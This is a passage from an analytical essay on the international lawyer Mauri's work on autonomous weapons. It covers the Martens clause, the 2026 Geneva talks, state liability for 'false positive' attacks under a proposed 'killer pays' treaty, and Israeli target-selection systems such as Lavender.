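Mauri conceded that no weapon has ever been banned under the clause alone. He also acknowledged that the meaning of "humanity" changes over time, which invites arbitrary readings, so calling autonomous weapons unlawful on this basis might be mere rhetoric. He thought both objections could be overcome if states held a principled discussion in time and asked whether machines should kill people as well as whether they can do so within the rules. But if the prohibition depends on a discussion he hopes states will hold, it is hard to say that it already exists.

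His better answer to the charge of arbitrariness was that different traditions reach the same conclusion. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen started from Kant's view that rational beings have a worth beyond price. Thompson Chengeta relied on *ubuntu*, an African idea that nobody can be human in isolation. Both oppose letting machines decide to kill, and neither relies on Catholic theology. But agreement among writers who oppose the weapons does not amount to a public conscience.

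One of Mauri's own historical examples shows the danger of relying on public revulsion. In 1139 a church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians. Mauri explained that the crossbow let a peasant with little training shoot down a knight, which chivalric society found intolerable. The condemnation was sincere, but it protected a social order more than it protected humanity. Benvenuti's formula gives lawyers no way to tell which of these public revulsion is protecting.

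In 2013 Tyler Evans went further, writing that appeals to the clause encourage "sensationalist, fear-mongering rhetoric" meant to persuade the public and impressionable states. Mauri quoted this without answering it separately, but his account of the clause's history is a partial reply, since courts have used the clause in reasoned judgments. Evans's complaint about how campaigners use it may still be fair.

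The American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher raised a more serious problem in the same year. They accepted that the clause might fill gaps in the law, but denied that autonomous weapons reveal one, because the existing rules on weapons and attacks already cover them. Mauri's thesis had found that none of those rules requires a human being to decide. Schmitt and Thurnher can take this silence as permission, while Mauri sees it as the gap. Under the clause, lawyers should not infer permission from silence, which helps Mauri, but they would still need a separate reason to infer a prohibition. His reason is the disputed claim that humanity now requires human deliberation.

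### The Holy See and the Geneva talks in 2026

The Holy See has kept to its position under Pope Leo XIV. In May 2026 Leo devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, as Newsweek reported in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). According to Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, on 30 October the pope called for states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He said the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". "Oversight" could mean less than the control over each attack that Mauri found in the Holy See's earlier statements.

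The Holy See then submitted a position paper to the CCW conference in November, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See asked for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets. Mauri had made the same distinction between people and objects in 2020.

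In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The first session of the Group of Governmental Experts had ended without a definition almost nine years earlier. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, one objection was enough to block the proposal.

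They agreed on a two-year mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, described it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The drafters will settle the instrument's legal form only at the end, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Campaigners were less impressed, and one of them, Beatrice Fihn, called the mandate "pushing the can down the road" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

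Both sides of the argument over the Martens clause can use this outcome. Support from about 100 states is some evidence of a public conscience. That support appears to have grown since 2020, when Mauri counted 30 states calling for a prohibition, although a state may want binding rules without wanting a full ban. But several of the states most likely to build the weapons have refused to be bound, which makes it harder to argue that a customary prohibition already exists. The new instrument is due by 2028. The News International reported that some observers and former military officials already want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single government could block a text.

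## Work at the University of Palermo since October 2022

Mauri returned to Palermo on 17 October 2022 as a tenure-track researcher in international law. The post lasted three years, and he became an associate professor the day after it ended. He teaches international law in the university's law degree.

Since 2023 he has led HYDRA, a project on "hybrid threats", meaning hostile acts by which one state tries to destabilise another without open war. Italy's National Recovery and Resilience Plan funds it, and Mauri (2024) lists research units at the universities of Palermo, Cagliari and Teramo. He had touched on the subject before he joined the university, in a February 2022 talk in Palermo on how NATO responds to cyber threats. The talk was part of a conference about the crisis on the border between Poland and Belarus.

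HYDRA returned to that border in a conference on 21 November 2025, which Mauri and his colleague Francesco Gatta initiated. According to the University of Palermo's *Migrants as a Sword or as a Shield* (2025), it covered states that use migrants to destabilise their neighbours and how the law can respond while protecting the migrants' rights. The programme, the University of Palermo's *Instrumentalization of migration and hybrid threats* (2025), includes a talk on Lithuania's case against Belarus at the International Court of Justice. Mauri also lectures military audiences on hybrid threats. In a declaration on the Italian defence ministry's website, Mauri (2025) listed a 12 February 2025 engagement to speak on new forms of hostilities and hybrid threats.

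A smaller part of his work is about war in space. In 2022 he published an article and a chapter on anti-satellite weapons, and that November a blog post on Russia's claim that some commercial satellite constellations are military targets. His 2024 chapter "Hybrid Warfare in Outer Space" combines the two subjects. The University of Palermo's research archive also lists a 2026 chapter with De Sena, his former supervisor, titled "Diritto internazionale: la fine delle regole?" ("International law: the end of the rules?").

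### The state's excuse in the thesis

Space law also gave Mauri a model for a problem he had only partly solved in his thesis. The problem is whether a state owes anything when an autonomous weapon it used kills a civilian and nobody intended or could have foreseen the death.

In 2019 Mauri called state responsibility the least explored way of dealing with such cases and possibly the most promising. States can afford to pay, and a claim against a state does not prevent the prosecution of a soldier. He saw little difficulty in attributing the weapon's conduct to the state. A commander or police officer decides to deploy it, and a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their orders. He thought the state should also answer when the weapon does something the officials did not foresee.

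The harder problem was force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet its obligations. A government might argue that nobody could have predicted or stopped its software's decision. Mauri replied that a government that buys self-learning weapons knows they may behave unexpectedly, especially if the manufacturer has warned it. He added that a state cannot use the excuse if its own conduct, such as deploying the weapon, helped cause the situation, and that international tribunals have rarely accepted it.

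He also argued that the main rules at stake, including the right to life and the rule of distinction, are peremptory, so no excuse of this kind can justify breaching them. If that is right, the other replies are unnecessary. Mauri nevertheless left the question open and conceded that human control over each attack would make the excuse harder to invoke.

He then considered a proposal by the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for a treaty on "war torts", her term for serious wrongs committed through autonomous weapons. The treaty would make states strictly liable for them, meaning liable without proof of fault. Mauri thought this would be the best solution but doubted that states would agree to it. He also found that autonomous weapons would mostly worsen existing problems with reparations. Victims already struggle to sue a state, because foreign states have immunity and courts avoid judging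 acts of government.

### Three kinds of wrongful attack

Mauri developed the idea of strict liability in a talk at Terni in September 2022 and, a few weeks later, at an expert workshop in Amsterdam commissioned by the Dutch defence ministry. The talk led to "Chi uccide paga", an Italian article in *La responsabilità contrattuale ed extracontrattuale nelle moderne società del rischio*, a 2023 collection by Berti de Marinis, Estancona Pérez and Gallardo Rodríguez. The workshop led to "'Killer Pays'", a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, an open-access book edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen in 2024. The two texts make the same argument, but the Italian one includes more human rights law.

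Both begin with the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks, who warned in the 1960s that international law would one day have to deal with liability for "cybernetic error". Mauri wanted to test whether the accountability gap makes autonomous weapons unlawful. He divided wrongful attacks into deliberate, careless and blameless ones.

Mauri's example of a deliberate violation is an army sending a weapon into a city when it was built for underwater use and cannot tell targets apart. Civilian deaths are likely or certain. The state is responsible under existing law, and its officials may be guilty of war crimes. In the same book, Dan Saxon discussed a real campaign in which software did not obscure responsibility. Russia launched at least 13 waves of missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's energy system between October 2022 and February 2023, many of them with Iranian Shahed drones. Saxon argued that the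 repeated attacks probably included war crimes. The campaign is only partly comparable to Mauri's example, because people program a Shahed's target before launch.

A careless violation occurs when the army aims at a lawful target but has tested the weapon badly, planned poorly or ignored a known defect. Here Mauri had to decide whether state responsibility requires fault. The general rules on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission drafted in 2001, do not require it, but the particular obligation that the state is said to have broken may. The duties of precaution in humanitarian law require "constant care" and "feasible" measures, so a state breaks them only if it falls below a standard of care. An army that fields an inadequately tested weapon falls below that standard, so existing law again covers the case.

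The difficult case is an error for which no one is to blame, which Mauri called a "false positive". Suppose an army has tested a weapon thoroughly, chosen a suitable area and supervised the mission, but the weapon misidentifies a farmer carrying a pipe as a fighter with a rocket launcher. If no reasonable check would have revealed the problem, then in Mauri's view the state has broken no obligation and is not responsible.

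### Does an honest mistake excuse the state?

This conclusion depends on how the law treats people's honest mistakes. Mauri relied on several cases. A claims commission found that Ethiopia had not broken the law when its bombs went astray in Eritrea, and called such errors tragic consequences of war. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia saw no reason to investigate a pilot who had twice hit a passenger train while attacking a bridge. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon called the strike an "honest mistake". The United States has often paid victims' families in such cases without admitting any legal duty to.

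In the Italian article, Mauri added *McCann*, a 1995 case in which British soldiers in Gibraltar shot suspects they wrongly believed were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers believed this honestly and for good reasons, but it found against the United Kingdom because the authorities had planned the operation badly. The judgment shows how a state may be responsible even when the person who fired is excused.

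These cases support Mauri's reading but do not prove it. As he acknowledged, the NATO committee was considering whether to prosecute individuals, and a payment without an admission shows only that a government preferred not to admit anything. One can still argue that attacking a civilian breaches the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed. On that view, the state that killed the farmer is already responsible, so there is no gap for a new treaty to fill.

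Magda Pacholska, in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023), also found the real uncertainty in how humanitarian law treats mistakes, a problem much older than AI, and argued that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. Bérénice Boutin's *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also covers the time before a weapon is used. A state may be responsible if, while developing or buying a system, it fails to ensure that the system can comply with the law. If investigators look back that far, many errors that seem blameless could turn out to be the result of carelessness.

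Mauri agreed that existing law covers deliberate and careless attacks, and that the gap for civilian harm extends beyond AI. He disagrees with Pacholska and Boutin mainly about whether enough cases remain to require a new rule.

The boundary between a careless and a blameless error is also less clear than his three categories suggest. An army may learn from testing that its weapon misidentifies one person in every thousand. Nobody can predict which person, but the army knows that such errors will happen. If knowing the rate is enough for fault, few errors will count as false positives. Otherwise, an army could call almost any death blameless after measuring how often its weapon fails. Mauri wanted the system to give an intelligible explanation so that investigators could distinguish a malfunction from a false positive, but explaining one error does not determine how high an error rate an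 army may accept.

### Who would pay

Mauri considered two ways to compensate the victims of false positives. One was for courts to interpret existing duties more strictly, as he thought the European Court had done in *Kotilainen* (2020). A man had shot people at a Finnish school with a gun he owned legally. The Court found no real and immediate risk that the authorities should have known about, yet it held Finland responsible because the police should have taken the gun away. Mauri thought this came close to liability without fault. But the Court still found that the police had failed to act as they should have, so the case is weak support for liability where nobody did anything wrong.

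Mauri himself had little confidence in this solution, because it would stretch the law and work only against states that have accepted the supervision of a court or similar body. He named the United States, Israel, China and Russia as states that would escape it.

He preferred a new treaty based on the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not the state was at fault. If the satellite hits another satellite in space, the state must pay only if it was at fault. Mauri explained that both satellite operators have chosen to take part in a dangerous activity, while people on the ground have not. A civilian near an autonomous weapon is in the same position as the people on the ground.

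His treaty would keep the ordinary rules for deliberate and careless attacks and add strict liability for false positives. It would also contain:

- demanding standards for testing and evaluating weapons before use;
- duties to prevent errors, and a way for states to exchange good practice;
- compensation for death, injury and damage to property;
- a claims commission open to individuals, or a duty on states to provide a remedy in their own courts.

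Under this rule, the state that used the weapon would pay the victims, who include survivors, the families of the dead and the owners of damaged property. The soldier and the manufacturer would not pay, despite the slogan "killer pays". Mauri adapted the slogan from the "polluter pays" principle of environmental law, which makes those who carry out a dangerous but lawful activity bear its costs.

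The space convention is a discouraging precedent in practice. Only states can bring claims under it, and they must start with diplomacy. The best-known case followed the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 in Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid half of what Canada had asked for and did not expressly accept liability. The English chapter describes the decisions of the convention's claims commission as binding, but they bind only if the parties agree, as the Italian article correctly explains. This makes the convention look weaker. To correct these defects, Mauri proposes letting victims bring claims themselves.

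One objection is that states might pay for the people they kill by mistake and carry on. Mauri answered that payment would not release a state from its duties of care, and that the ordinary rules would still apply if it neglected them. That is correct in law, but a government accused of carelessness would have a strong reason to call the death a false positive, since it could then pay without admitting a violation. Victims who had already received money would have less reason to contest this, and the government would hold most of the evidence.

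The treaty would also treat similar victims differently. A family whose house was destroyed by mistake would have a right to compensation if an autonomous weapon did it, but if a pilot did it, the family would still depend on the pilot's government to offer a payment. Mauri could defend starting with autonomous weapons, but the argument from the victims' needs applies equally to both cases. He admitted that the states most likely to build the weapons might refuse to join the treaty.

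The chapter is more convincing as a reply to people who want to ban autonomous weapons because of the accountability gap. If a treaty can fill that gap, the gap is a poor reason to call the weapons inherently unlawful. Mauri concluded that if autonomous weapons are "abhorrent", it is for another reason, and he mentioned human dignity as a possible one.

### The Israeli army's target lists

Mauri's treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, not decision support systems, which propose a target and leave the decision to a person. In *Numeri, persone, umanità*, Mauri (2024) discusses Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three decision support systems that the Israeli army has reportedly used against Hamas. Only the article's abstract is publicly available in the university's archive.

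According to the abstract, an investigative article had alleged that operators had about 20 seconds to select a target and that the systems' margin of error was around 10 per cent. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the same figures in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel reportedly proposes buildings, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy signals when a marked person has entered the family home.

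The army disputed this account in a statement that *The Guardian* published the same month. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

If the allegations are accurate, reviewing 1,000 names at 20 seconds each would take a little over five and a half hours. If the 10 per cent figure is the share of marked people whom the system marked wrongly, 100 of the 1,000 would not be militants, and the reviewer would spend about 33 minutes in total on those 100 people. Even if the reviewer caught half of the errors, 50 people would remain on the list by mistake. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 167 hours, or nearly 21 eight-hour working days.

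The figures do not include how many people died, how many marked people the army attacked, or how many relatives and neighbours were nearby. The 20 seconds may also have come after other checks, as the army's statement suggests.

Mauri concluded that decision support systems are not unlawful in themselves. An analyst could use one to find names that deserve a long investigation. But he found the systems' actual use inconsistent with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and with the principle of humanity.

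The case is clearest for precautions, which include verifying the target. Twenty seconds is hardly enough to examine the evidence that someone is a fighter, though it may be enough to confirm a name. A known error rate of one in ten is a reason to look more closely. Proportionality also requires a judgment about who else is in the building, which cannot be made from a list of names. In 2025 Amoroso doubted that AI can judge targets whose status depends on context. This also supports Mauri, because membership of an armed group often has to be inferred from ordinary contacts and movements.

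Supporters of the software could reply that human analysts make mistakes too. Without knowing how often analysts would have been wrong about the same people, nobody can tell whether the program made targeting worse. Mauri had taken this kind of comparison seriously in his thesis. The point about precautions still holds, however, because an army must take feasible steps to verify a target even if its program is more accurate than its analysts. The strongest challenge to Mauri's conclusion is the army's account that analysts check each person independently. If that is true, much of his case against the reported practice fails.

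The principle of humanity is harder to apply to these systems than to autonomous weapons. Mauri argued in 2020 that killing without human deliberation violates the principle, but with these systems a person does decide. A possible answer appears in his thesis, which discusses the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's view that a program might supply a list of targets if a person deliberates about each one before attacking. If the person just approves what the computer proposes, human control is nominal. This would explain why Mauri questioned whether the operators kept meaningful human control, although it doesn't settle how much deliberation is enough.

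Mauri also worried that such systems affect how people interpret and apply the rules. If armies treat a few seconds of review as normal, they may start to regard it as all that is feasible. He hoped that international and domestic judges would use the principle of humanity to resist this.

Together, the two works raise a practical problem. Under the "killer pays" treaty, a state would owe compensation for an autonomous weapon's error even if nobody was at fault. If the state added a person who approved each target in 20 seconds, it could argue that the weapon was no longer autonomous, so strict liability did not apply. The victim's family would then have to prove carelessness. A treaty that also covered attacks based on a computer's proposals would remove the incentive to add such a person, but states would probably be even less willing to sign it.
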